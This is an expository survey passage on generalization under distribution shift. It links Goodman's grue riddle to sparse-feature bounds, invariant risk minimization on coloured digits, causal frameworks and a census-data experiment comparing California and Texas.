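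Anyone can invent more properties like grue, so banning that one word would not help much. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) therefore requires a real solution to cover more than this one case. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) applies the point to machine learning and argues that no notion of simplicity is privileged. On this view, researchers bring in their prior beliefs whenever they choose a model's structure, training process or settings.

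Aaronson had suggested a partial remedy in an earlier essay, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A programming language might offer the function F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy in place of multiplication. Multiplication looks complicated in this language, but a programmer who can also add, subtract and halve can recover it as (F(x, y) − F(x, 0) + y)/2. This translation has a fixed length, so it matters less as programs get longer. The choice of language may therefore have little effect on how the size of a hypothesis grows with the size of the problem. The hypotheses about emeralds, however, differ only by a short clause about a date, and Aaronson does not claim to have solved the riddle.

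### Habits, kinds and local facts

Goodman's own solution relied on how people have used the two words in the past. People have often extended "green" from cases they have seen to cases they haven't, and hardly anyone has done so with "grue". Goodman called "green" the better entrenched predicate, and proposed that when two hypotheses fit the evidence but conflict, we should drop the one with the less entrenched predicate. This plausibly describes what people do, but it is a weak justification, because a community that had always spoken of grue would be equally entitled to expect blue emeralds.

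Quine (1969) looked for the difference between green and grue in the things themselves. A predicate can be extended to new cases if it is true of all and only the things of some kind, and green emeralds form a kind. Two green emeralds resemble each other more than a green one resembles a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. Quine conceded that the general notion of similarity has dubious scientific standing. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he writes that natural selection probably produced our sense of similarity, and that standards from theoretical science later replace it. But natural selection has operated only before t, so an animal with an inborn sense of grue would have made the same predictions as one with an inborn sense of green, and would have survived just as well.

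Norton argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that no schema for inductive inference works everywhere, and that each inference gets its warrant from facts about a particular domain. For example, a few samples of bismuth that melt at 271°C justify the belief that all bismuth does, because samples of one chemical element generally share such properties. An inference of the same form about wax would be much less justified, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. For emeralds, the relevant fact is that gems of one type generally share physical properties such as colour, but not grue-like properties.

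A follower of Goodman could reply by redefining everything at once, so that each fact about gems has a grue-like counterpart. Norton answers with a thought experiment in which every length and duration doubles overnight and every mass halves. (The example ignores gravity, which would reveal the change.) Green light, with a frequency of 550 terahertz, would drop to 275 terahertz, which is infrared. But every clock and prism would change to match, so no measurement could detect the difference. On Norton's account, someone who says that emeralds became infrared last night and someone who says that they stayed green are describing the same world in different units. The grue hypothesis makes a distinct prediction only if the rest of the world keeps its ordinary description, and then ordinary facts can be used against it.

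This is a good answer for science as a whole, although, as Norton acknowledges, we know the fact about gems only through further inductions in gemology and chemistry. A classifier is in a worse position because it has only the features in its training data, which may not include the facts needed to choose between the rules.

### Cats, dogs and the top-left pixel

Aaronson and colleagues apply the riddle to image classification. Suppose a system learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. The system might learn the intended rule, or it might learn to answer "dog" whenever exactly one of two statements is true: "this is a cat" and "the pixel is red". Logicians call this combination exclusive or (XOR). When the pixel is red, both statements are true of a cat and only one is true of a dog, so "cat XOR red" gives the right answer for every training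 image. The rule gets every image wrong if the pixel is blue.

They prefer the intended rule because it depends on fewer features. They assume that the world reaches a learner through distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels, and that the learner should prefer rules that depend on few of them. The XOR rule uses the pixel in addition to everything the intended rule uses. They treat grue the same way because it depends on colour and date, while green depends only on colour.

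A preference for sparse rules needs a defence, and their theorem provides one. Let f be the true labelling rule and h the rule that the learner picks, and let Feat(f) and Feat(h) be the sets of features on which they depend. Whether h is wrong about an input depends only on the features in

A = Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f)

because no other feature affects either rule's answer. If the features in A have the same joint distribution under D and D', then h errs equally often under both. Every other feature can change in any way at all. For example, if all the test images have a blue top-left pixel, the supports of D and D' have no image in common, and the weight ratio over whole images is zero. The rule that ignores the pixel still works as well as before. So sparsity permits extrapolation in the strict sense, provided the new values appear only in features that neither rule uses.

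It is not enough for the training and test distributions to agree on the features that the true rule uses, as Aaronson and colleagues show with a two-feature example. Let the true rule be f(x) = x₁, and suppose that x₂ is 0 throughout training. The rule h(x) = x₁ XOR x₂ then fits every training example. If x₂ is 1 throughout testing, h is always wrong, even though the distribution of x₁, the only feature f uses, has not changed.

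The theorem therefore gives different guarantees to different rules that fit the same data. It covers the rule "x₁" on every test distribution where the distribution of x₁ is unchanged, but it covers "x₁ XOR x₂" only where the joint distribution of both features is unchanged. If f and h each depend on at most k features, A contains at most 2k features, and the learner doesn't have to know Feat(f) in advance. It can use unlabelled test inputs to check whether the distribution of the features in Feat(h) has changed.

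It cannot check a feature that the true rule uses but h does not. Someone who learns to cross the road in Britain learns that the nearest traffic comes from the right. The correct rule also depends on the country, but the country never varied during training, so a preference for sparse rules will discard that feature. Unlike in the red-pixel example, the simpler rule is the dangerous one here, because it gives the wrong direction in countries that drive on the right.

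The theorem also holds without exact agreement on A, as long as the weight ratio, computed over the features in A instead of whole inputs, is at least some positive value r. The required sample size then grows by a factor of about 1/r.

### The cost of not knowing which features matter

If the k relevant features were known, a learner could use a class H_k of rules on those features alone. Since they aren't known, it has to consider a copy of H_k for every choice of k features out of n. The remaining step in the proof is to show that the union of these copies, though large, is still easy to learn.

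Take M classes, each with VC dimension at most d, and suppose that together they can label some set of v inputs in all 2^v ways. At least one of the classes must then produce 2^v/M of these labellings by itself. But a class of VC dimension d produces a number of labellings that grows only like the d-th power of v, which is a tiny share of 2^v once v is well above 2d. Working out how large v can be before these two facts conflict gives

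v ≤ 4d + 10 ln M

There are at most n^k ways to choose k features out of n, so ln M is at most k ln n. The search therefore adds at most 10k ln n to the VC dimension. Putting the steps together, it is enough to have

m ≥ C · (VCdim(H_k) + k log n)/(rε) · log(1/(δrε))

training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the union that fits them errs on at most a fraction ε of D', for every D' whose weight ratio on A is at least r.

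For a million features and k = 20, there are about 4 × 10^101 ways to choose the features, but the search term is only 10 × 20 × ln(1,000,000), or about 2,763. A billion features would raise it to about 4,145. If the rules are thresholds on a weighted sum of 20 features, H_k has VC dimension 21, and the union over all choices of 20 features from the million has VC dimension at most 2,847, compared with 1,000,001 for thresholds on a weighted sum of all million features.

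The bound for finite classes shows that 4,910 messages are enough if every set of 20 features has its own thousand rules, compared with 231 for the single set of a thousand rules in the first spam example.

The number of examples needed stays small only if the rules are simple as well as sparse. If H_k contains every possible rule on 20 yes-or-no features, its VC dimension is 2^20, which is over a million, so learning already takes many examples and the search for the right features adds comparatively few. The theorem also bounds only the number of examples, not the computing time. Nobody could try 4 × 10^101 sets of features one by one, and Aaronson and colleagues leave explicit algorithms as an open problem.

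They also prove a version for noisy labels, or for cases where no sparse rule is exactly right. The learner picks the sparse rule with the fewest training errors, and its test error is at most

(opt + λ)/r + ε

where opt is the lowest training error of any sparse rule and λ is the lowest joint error, as in the domain adaptation bound. Suppose that one sparse rule errs on 5% of D and 5% of D', and that no sparse rule does better on either. With r = 1 the bound is 15% plus ε, and with r = 0.5 it is 30% plus ε. The required sample now grows with 1/(rε)² instead of roughly 1/(rε).

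### From features to directions

Few interesting rules about images depend on only 20 pixels. Even "this picture is bright" depends on all of them, although it depends on them only through their average. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the features, however many features go into each sum. They call such a rule a subspace junta. ("Junta" is computer scientists' word for a function that a few inputs control.) Formally,

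f(x) = g(Wx)

where W is a table of weights that turns n features into k sums, and g is a rule on those k numbers. The first layer of a neural network computes weighted sums like these. Sparse rules are the special case in which each sum contains a single feature.

Nearly the same argument about shift applies here, but A is now the subspace spanned by the weight vectors of h and f. D and D' must agree, exactly or approximately, on the projections of the inputs onto A. Changes in the inputs at right angles to A are harmless.

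Counting the rules is harder because there are infinitely many possible weights, so the union argument no longer works. Even a single fixed g can produce a class of infinite VC dimension. For example, suppose g rounds a number down and answers 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. Three inputs lie on a line through the origin, at distances 2, 4 and 8, and we want the labels 1, 0, 1. If we choose a direction whose angle to the line has cosine 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary, the weighted sums are 1.25, 2.5 and 5. These round down to 1, 2 and 5, which give the labels we want. The binary digits of the cosine are the labels, and each doubling of the distance moves the next digit into the units place, where it determines whether the rounded number is odd or even. The same method works for any number of inputs and any labels.

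To exclude such rules, Aaronson and colleagues restrict g to a fixed logical combination of t polynomial inequalities of degree at most ℓ. This still includes many neural networks, such as those built from the common ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The VC dimension is then at most

2 · (kn + t · B) · log₂(12t(ℓ + 1))

where B is the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree ℓ in k variables. For a million features, k = 20 and one quadratic inequality, this is about 207 million. An ordinary quadratic rule on a million features has about 500 billion coefficients, so the restriction to 20 sums helps a great deal. But a quadratic rule on 20 individual features has a bound of only about 3,700, search included. The difference isn't just a matter of loose bounds, because even rules that use a single weighted sum have a VC dimension of at least n. Freedom from a particular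 choice of features therefore costs a number of examples proportional to n, where sparsity costs only its logarithm.

### From California to Texas

To see whether sparse rules generalize better in practice, Aaronson and colleagues trained models on data from one US state and tested them on data from another. The models predicted from 2024 census survey data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Restricting the data to the 30 most common occupations left 81,451 people from California and 58,797 from Texas.

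The models received 29 items of information about each person. Each categorical item became several yes-or-no columns, one for each possible answer, which made 711 columns in total. Only 287 of them came from the ten features in the standard version of the task, such as age, education and hours worked. The rest were possible distractions.

The model was logistic regression, which adds up weighted columns and converts the total into a probability. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights pushes many of them to exactly zero, so a stronger penalty leaves fewer columns in use. The experiment used 17 penalty strengths, each with five random splits of the Californian data into 80% for training and 20% for validation. Each accuracy below is the average of two accuracies, one for people above the income threshold and one for people below it.

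| Columns in use (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.817 |
| 42 | 0.863 | 0.854 |
| 102 | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| 311 | 0.877 | 0.865 |
| 604 | 0.877 | 0.854 |
| 672 | 0.877 | 0.829 |
| 701 | 0.877 | 0.790 |
| 702 | 0.876 | 0.773 |

Models using up to 102 columns lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when tested in Texas instead of California, while the densest model lost more than ten. Validation in California showed almost no sign of this drop, because accuracy there varied by no more than about a fifth of a percentage point from 102 columns onwards. California accuracy was highest at 449 columns, where Texas accuracy was already about half a point below its peak.

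Aaronson and colleagues also measured how much the distribution of each column differed between the states. The largest difference among the columns in use began to climb at around 100 columns, close to where accuracy in Texas peaked. This fits their account, but they note that it does not verify the theorem's condition, which concerns the joint distribution of all the features in A, because they measured columns one at a time. Nobody knows which features the true rule for income depends on, and the rule may also differ between the states.

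The table also shows that accuracy in Texas fell by more than five points as the number of columns rose from 672 to 702, and the last 1.7 points of that drop came with an average of about one extra column. The added columns can hardly explain the drop. Weakening the penalty also lets the weights grow, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of using few columns from the benefit of keeping their weights small.

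### Where the features come from

A speaker of Goodman's language can use the same theorem. Suppose a jeweller sorts stones into two trays, and before t all the green stones went left and all the blue ones right. Half the stones sorted before t are green, and so are half of those sorted after it. In our language the features are colour and date, and the only one-feature rule that fits is "left if green". In the other language the features are grue-or-bleen and date, and the only such rule is "left if grue". The single feature in each rule has the same distribution before and after t, so the overlap condition holds in both languages, yet the two speakers make opposite predictions about every later stone.

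The theorem is correct in both languages. It assumes that the true rule depends on at most k features, and for k = 1 this assumption can hold in only one of them. With k = 2, both rules are within the limit in both languages. The guarantee then no longer covers whichever rule is mistaken, because A includes the date and no training example comes from after t.

Aaronson's earlier point about translation applies here. If the invented features all use the same date, a speaker of one language needs at most one extra feature to express a rule from the other. For a million features, that raises the search term by about 138. The choice of language therefore hardly affects how much data a learner needs, but it determines which of the two rules the learner prefers.

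Subspace juntas don't remove this dependence. With them, the theorem gives the same result when individual features are replaced by weighted sums of those features, but grue is not a weighted sum of colour and date. If green and "before t" count as +1, and blue and "after t" as −1, grue is the product of colour and date.

For some features, we have good reason to prefer our language. A camera can detect green without a clock, but a grue detector would need one. This is a local fact of the kind Norton has in mind, and it supports using light intensities as basic features. The columns of a census table are harder to defend this way. In the income data, place of birth takes up many columns, so a rule about people born in Europe would need dozens of them. If the survey had recorded continent instead, the same rule would need only one, so which rules are sparse depends on how the table is designed.

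Even when the features are fixed, sparsity doesn't always distinguish between rules that fit the training data. Suppose every cat in the training images is indoors and every dog is outdoors. "Cat if it has a cat's face" and "cat if it is indoors" both fit perfectly, and each might use a single feature. The set A contains both features, and if half the test images show cats outdoors or dogs indoors, the weight ratio is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee. Sparsity can even favour the indoor rule, if recognizing a cat's face takes a dozen features and recognizing a room takes one.

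A few exceptions in the training data would change this. If the two features disagree in one training image in a thousand and in half of the test images, the ratio is 0.002 and the learner needs about 500 times as many examples as it would without a shift. If they never disagree under D, more data from D cannot help, and the learner needs images from another source that includes some cats outdoors.

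## Coloured digits: relationships that hold in every environment

A learner with several collections of photographs can notice which relationships change from one collection to another. If 90% of the cats are indoors in one collection and 80% in another, the link between cats and rooms varies, but a cat has a cat's face in both. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turn this observation into a learning method. They call each setting where data is collected an environment, and each environment has its own distribution. The training environments together make up D, and D' is another environment, from which the learner has no data.

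Researchers often discard this information by shuffling together data from different sources. For example, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, mixes digits from different writers so that its training and test sets resemble each other. This removes the evidence of what stays the same from one writer to the next.

Arjovsky and colleagues built their main experiment from these digits. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a classifier that recognises every digit correctly matches the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green according to its label, again with random exceptions. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

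During training, colour predicts the label better than the digit does. When the two indicate different labels, colour is right 57% of the time in the first environment and 75% in the second. Over both environments together, no rule can therefore have higher expected accuracy than answering by colour, which is right 85% of the time. In the test environment, answering by colour is right 10% of the time.

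| Predictor | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training here means minimizing the average error over all the training data. Its training accuracy exceeds 85% only because it fits the random flips of particular images. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) scores about 17 points lower than ordinary training on the training data but about 50 points higher on the test. IRM receives coloured images, and nothing in its input marks colour as the feature to ignore.

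### What the method minimizes

"Answer by colour" is the most accurate colour-based rule in both training environments, so accuracy alone would not expose the problem with colour. But the odds that colour is right are 4 to 1 in the first environment and 9 to 1 in the second, so no single level of confidence in the rule suits both. The odds that the digit is right are 3 to 1 in both environments.

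An invariant predictor is one whose relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. To find one, IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts some information from the input, and a final step w, which turns that information into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the method solves

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w must be the best final step for Φ in every training environment

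The loss has to penalize misplaced confidence as well as wrong answers, as the usual losses do. Colour then fails the condition, because its best final step gives odds of 4 to 1 in one environment and 9 to 1 in the other. A representation that discards the whole image can meet the condition, because its best guess may be the same everywhere. The sum of losses is meant to rule out such useless solutions.

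Solving this problem exactly is hard, because every change to Φ means finding the best final step again in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fix w at 1 and minimize

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + c · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope shows whether scaling all the predictor's scores up or down would reduce the loss in environment e. For example, a colour-based predictor fitted to the pooled data gives odds of a little under 6 to 1. That is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second, so neither slope is zero and the predictor is penalised in both. The constant c sets the size of the penalty.

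### A linear example with two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues also give an example small enough to solve by hand. The task is to predict a number Y from two others, X₁ and X₂:

- X₁ is random, with mean 0 and variance s
- Y = X₁ + noise of variance s
- X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

So X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The value of s is 10 in the first training environment and 20 in the second.

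A learner with data only from the first environment would rely mostly on X₂. The best linear prediction is 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.91, compared with 10 for predicting from X₁ alone. Nothing in the data indicates a problem with this choice. But if somebody holds X₂ at 1,000 in the test environment, the mean squared error of this prediction rises to about 826,000, while the error from X₁ alone is still 10.

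The second environment changes the conclusion. For a predictor of the form aX₁ + bX₂, scaling cannot reduce the error in an environment when

s · (a + 2b − a² − 2ab − 2b²) = b²

With s = 10 alone, an ellipse of pairs (a, b) satisfies this equation, including the pair that relies on X₂. With both environments, the same a and b must satisfy it for s = 10 and s = 20. Then b² must equal both 10 times and 20 times the same number, so that number is 0 and b is 0. This leaves a = a², so a is 0 or 1. The only predictors left are "always 0" and "X₁", and X₁ has the lower error.

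The two environments differed only in their noise levels, and nobody interfered with X₂ in either. Comparing them still identifies the only useful linear rule that would keep working if someone did. Optimizing for the worst training environment would not have found this rule. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, that approach amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the training errors, and every such average favours X₂ here.

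### The assumption about causes

The method relies on the causes of the label acting in the same way everywhere, while other correlations vary. Arjovsky and colleagues formalise this with a structural equation model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations. Environments may differ by any interventions that don't change the expected label given its direct causes and that keep the label's noise within finite limits. The predictor with the lowest worst-case error then uses only the label's direct causes.

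This is often a reasonable assumption about physical mechanisms. Pushing a barometer's needle breaks the correlation between the needle and the weather, but does not change how air pressure affects either of them. The regularity can also hold when it is hard to say which quantity causes which. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, for example, holds across a wide range of experiments.

Comparing environments can succeed where a preference for sparse rules would choose colour, but only if the unreliable correlation between colour and label varies across the training environments. If colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments, it would have passed the test for invariance, and the method would have chosen it for its higher accuracy.

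### How many environments are enough

Two environments were enough to show that colour is unreliable, but real images have many unreliable features, and a combination of them can look reliable even when none is reliable alone. Suppose that the stroke thickness of a digit also varies with the label. In the first environment the label shifts colour by 1 unit and thickness by 3, and in the second it shifts colour by 3 and thickness by 1. If the noise is the same throughout, the sum of the two features shifts by 4 in both environments, so it passes the test. The sum would badly mislead the learner in an environment where both shifts were −2. A third training environment, with shifts of 2 and 1, would reveal that the sum is unreliable, because no combination of the two features shifts by the same nonzero amount in all three.

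Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove the general version. In their model, the label shifts every feature, and each feature has normally distributed noise. The shifts are the same in every environment for the invariant features and vary between environments for the others, the environmental features. If the observed inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Each environment imposes one equation on the weights of a combination of environmental features that passes IRM's test, so with too few environments such a combination exists. IRM will use it, because it adds information to the invariant features and so lowers the training loss. There can even be a predictor that passes the test, uses only environmental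 features and has a lower training error than the best invariant one.

With 10 invariant and 1,000 environmental features, the learner needs 1,001 environments. The guarantee in the original paper would have required more than 1,100. Few datasets come from nearly that many sources.

When the inputs depend non-linearly on the features, more environments may not help either. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the environmental features near the typical inputs of the training environments and uses them everywhere else. Since almost no training inputs fall elsewhere, the invariance penalty is close to zero and shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. In a test environment far enough from all the training ones, this predictor treats nearly every input as an ordinarily trained predictor would. If the correlations are reversed there, its error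 can exceed 97%.

As before, two rules make the same predictions on D and different ones on D', but now both also appear invariant across the training environments. Training environments that covered the range of possible test environments would exclude the bad predictor, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ordinary training should then do just as well. Their result shows that such a predictor exists and nearly minimizes the objective, but not that training a real network would produce it. On the coloured digits, a neural network trained on two environments did learn to rely mostly on shape.

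### Labels that only show which side

The linear example was easier because its target was a number, and a few nearly noiseless points determine a straight line everywhere. A yes-or-no label shows only which side of a boundary an input lies on.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proves that when the training inputs are bounded and leave a gap around the true boundary between classes, every deterministic algorithm fails to reach the lowest possible error in some environment. Adding training environments doesn't help as long as the gap remains. Suppose the invariant features are two coordinates, and the training inputs form one cluster to the left of a vertical boundary and another to the right. A slightly tilted boundary separates the clusters equally well. If all the inputs in a test environment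 fall in the wedge between the two boundaries, a learner that picks the wrong boundary gets every label wrong, apart from label noise. In this setting, an algorithm can be guaranteed to reach the lowest possible error in every environment only if the invariant features of the test inputs stay within the support seen in training.

Even that is not enough for IRM. In another of their examples, the label equals a reliable feature, which is 0 or 1, and an unreliable feature usually has the same value. A classifier could add the reliable feature to half the unreliable one and answer 1 if the total is above 0.75. It makes no errors on any combination of zeros and ones, so no number of training environments with those values can rule it out. But if the unreliable feature is 10 in the test environment, the classifier always answers 1.

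Ahuja and colleagues add a preference for representations that carry less information. If the two features agree 90% of the time, keeping both takes about 1.47 bits and keeping either one takes 1 bit. Among the representations that allow error-free prediction, the one with the least information keeps only the reliable feature. On a simulated task of this kind with three environments, ordinary training erred on 42% of test inputs and IRM on 45%, and adding the preference reduced both error rates to about zero. With six environments, the preference still worked with ordinary training (2% error) but not with IRM (43%), so combining it with IRM was less dependable in practice than in theory.

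### Interventions that follow a hidden cause

Causal assumptions also need a limit on what interventions can do. For example, a study might record how much fertilizer farmers use (X) and the size of their harvest (Y), but not the quality of their soil (H). Good soil raises the harvest, and farmers with good soil also use more fertilizer. A new farmer then measures the soil and sets the fertilizer in strict proportion to its quality.

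Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove that the training data may not determine how to predict this farmer's harvests. Suppose that a unit of fertilizer adds β to the harvest and a unit of soil quality adds 1/σ. Rescaling the units of soil quality changes σ but leaves the distribution of everything on record exactly as it was. When the farmer sets X = iH, however, the best prediction multiplies X by

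β + 1/(iσ)

With β = 1 and i = 1, the best multiplier is 2 if σ is 1, and 11 if σ is 0.1. No amount of data from D helps to choose between them. The causal multiplier, β, is safe because its error never exceeds the contribution of the soil and the noise. Any other multiplier can have an arbitrarily large error, depending on σ.

Christiansen and colleagues also identify interventions that allow generalization. One possibility is that every intervention leaves the influence of H on X unchanged, for instance by adding a fixed amount of fertilizer to every field. Another is that at least one of the possible interventions cuts the link between H and X, as allocating fertilizer at random would. The causal function then has the lowest worst-case error. In both cases, the training data must also identify the causal function wherever D has support, and beyond that support the learner needs an assumption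 about how the function continues.

If interventions are mild, a predictor that also uses some non-causal correlation can have a lower worst-case error than the causal function. But it can do worse if the interventions turn out larger than expected, so choosing it relies on a forecast of their size.

### Why ordinary training often did as well

By 2020 researchers had proposed many methods for learning from several environments. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine of them, including IRM and ordinary training, on seven image datasets under equal conditions. They held out each environment in turn as the test environment and trained 45,900 networks. When they chose each method's settings using held-out images from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. *Probable Domain Generalization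 via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) later left out the coloured and rotated digits and reported averages of 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for IRM on the other five datasets.

Even on the coloured digits, the advantage of IRM depended on how the experimenters chose its settings. These accuracies are averages over three choices of test environment, so they are not comparable with the original results:

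| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The top-row result for the original split arises because colour is right 85% of the time in training and the digit only 75%. Anyone who picks settings by their accuracy on more training data will therefore pick those under which the network uses colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that every such rule needs its own untestable assumption about how the environments are related.

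Part of the explanation for the other datasets is that they pose a different problem. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that, apart from the coloured digits, the collection does not focus on spurious correlations. In one dataset, for example, the task is to recognise the same objects in photographs and cartoons, so a method that discards unstable correlations may have little to discard.

Another part is that people usually label images by looking at them. The shape of an animal then determines its label almost completely, and the background adds nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that in such cases a single rule can be right in every environment, so it is sensible to look for it by seeking zero training error. The coloured digits are unusual because their labels are randomly flipped, which makes colour informative even to someone who can read the digit. *Empirical or Invariant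 Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja and colleagues, 2020) reports that IRM had a large advantage on the original experiment but none on one of the paper's variants, in which the digit contains all the available information about the label.

These two explanations imply that the methods should help when an unreliable correlation is strong enough to dominate training, and some evidence from medicine supports this. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to clinical data and found significant gains over ordinary training only when the correlation was extreme. Even then, the methods performed well below a model trained without the correlation, so the choice of datasets is only part of the explanation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) uses further variants of the coloured digits, including some where colour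 is the reliable feature, to show that the practical version of IRM also has faults. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) attributes the failure to theories that assume many diverse environments, when most datasets have only a few.

How the benchmark is scored also matters. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) describes a choice between a rule that errs 30% of the time in every environment and one that errs 0% of the time in half of them and 50% in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second rule, whose average error is 25%. That rule also scores better on a benchmark that reports averages, although anyone worried about the worst environment would want the first.

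### What robustness to every shift would require

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a converse to the idea that causal knowledge makes a predictor robust: an agent that adapts well to a large enough family of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Its regret is the difference between the best achievable expected utility and the expected utility it achieves. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the values of the others, for instance by fixing it or adding a constant. They also include mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random.

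The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a patient has an infection, without examining the patient, and gets a point for being right. We tell it that, with probability q, somebody has exposed the patient to a germ, and that otherwise somebody has made sure the patient is healthy. If exposure leads to infection with probability θ, the patient is infected with probability qθ, and the best guess changes from "healthy" to "infected" when qθ passes one half. If an optimal agent changes its guess at q = 0.625, θ is therefore 0.8. If we repeat the test with shielding from the germ instead of exposure, and the guess changes at q = 0.833, the infection probability without exposure is 0.6. The difference shows that exposure causes infection. Richens and Everitt extend this procedure to all the variables that influence the utility, including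 hidden ones.

If the agent is optimal, the procedure recovers the causal model exactly. If the agent's regret is at most δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ for small δ, and the recovered model may lack weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, which include all common causes.
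- It knows which shift has occurred. (An agent that copes without being told satisfies this too, since it could ignore the information.)
- Its decision does not affect the utility by changing the environment, so diagnosis qualifies but treatment does not. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this restriction.
- At least one shift changes the best decision.
- The environment is not one of a negligible set of finely tuned exceptions, such as one where a variable changes only the spread of another and never the expected utility.

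"Learned a causal model" here means that the agent's decisions under all the shifts contain the same information as the model. The agent need not store anything resembling a causal diagram.

The IRM predictor for coloured digits does not meet the first condition. In the test environment, an agent that knew about the shift could answer the opposite of what the colour suggests and be right 90% of the time, whereas the best colour-blind predictor is right 75% of the time. Ignoring colour protects against the worst case and requires no knowledge of how the colours came about, but it has a regret of 15 points here. The theorem concerns agents that do nearly as well as possible after every shift, which is a much higher standard than protecting against the worst case.

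It also limits what anyone can learn from a single environment. Suppose fever and infection go together in the training data. A doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has taken a fever-reducing drug must know that removing the fever does not remove the infection. The joint distribution of fever and infection generally does not determine which causes which, so no learner can guarantee low regret under all such shifts from that distribution alone, without interventions, other environments or further assumptions. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes how an agent that has a causal model but does not know which shift has occurred can plan while updating its probabilities for both the state of the world and the shift.

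### A few labels from the test environment

Most learners face one particular D' instead of every possible shift, and much less may be enough for them. Inspired by IRM, Bhattacharjee and colleagues assume that D and D' share a representation, instead of assuming that the distance between them is small. They call this representation a feature projection, and the learner does not know in advance which one it is.

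Test labels are then needed only to identify the projection, and the training data supply the rest of the labelling rule. Suppose the coloured digits have just two candidate projections, one that keeps the shape and one that keeps the colour, and each leads to an ideal predictor. In the test environment, shape gives the right label 75% of the time and colour 10%. Ten labelled test images would then favour shape with a probability above 99.9%. This fits the benchmark result, where IRM's accuracy rose from 51.8% to 70.2% once the experimenters could choose its settings using images from the test environment.

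A larger collection of projections requires more labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure its size by its distance dimension. A learner that labels each test input like its nearest training input uses a projection only to compare distances, for example to decide which of two training images is closer to a test image. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore treat each projection as a rule for such comparisons, and define the distance dimension as the VC dimension of these rules. They derive bounds for linear maps and neural networks, and show that the learner can need far fewer test labels than it would without the shared projection.

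Ten test labels are enough only if the collection contains a suitable projection. If the test images showed digits in a script that never appeared in training, neither the shape projection nor the colour projection would place them near training images with the right labels, and the test labels would only let us identify the better of two bad predictors.

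## Continuing a smooth function beyond its training range

We can know what causes a label without knowing how those causes act at values nobody has tried. Suppose a farmer's records cover fields that received between 20 and 80 kilograms of fertilizer. To predict the harvest at 100 kilograms, the farmer has to assume something about how the harvest changes beyond 80. The obvious assumption is that it changes smoothly, but smoothness has several definitions, and they lead to very different predictions.

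To compare them, we can rescale the training range to run from −1 to 1 and assume for now that the learner knows the curve perfectly at every point in it.

### Two meanings of "smooth"

A function is infinitely differentiable if it has a slope everywhere, the slope has a slope everywhere, and so on without end. This property doesn't limit what the function does beyond x = 1, where the training range ends. For example, the function that is 0 up to x = 1 and e^(−1/(x − 1)) after that is infinitely differentiable, because its slope, the slope of its slope and so on are all zero at x = 1. Adding any multiple of it to the true curve gives another infinitely differentiable curve that fits the training range perfectly. At x = 2 the function is about 0.37, so adding a million times this function changes the prediction there by about 370,000.

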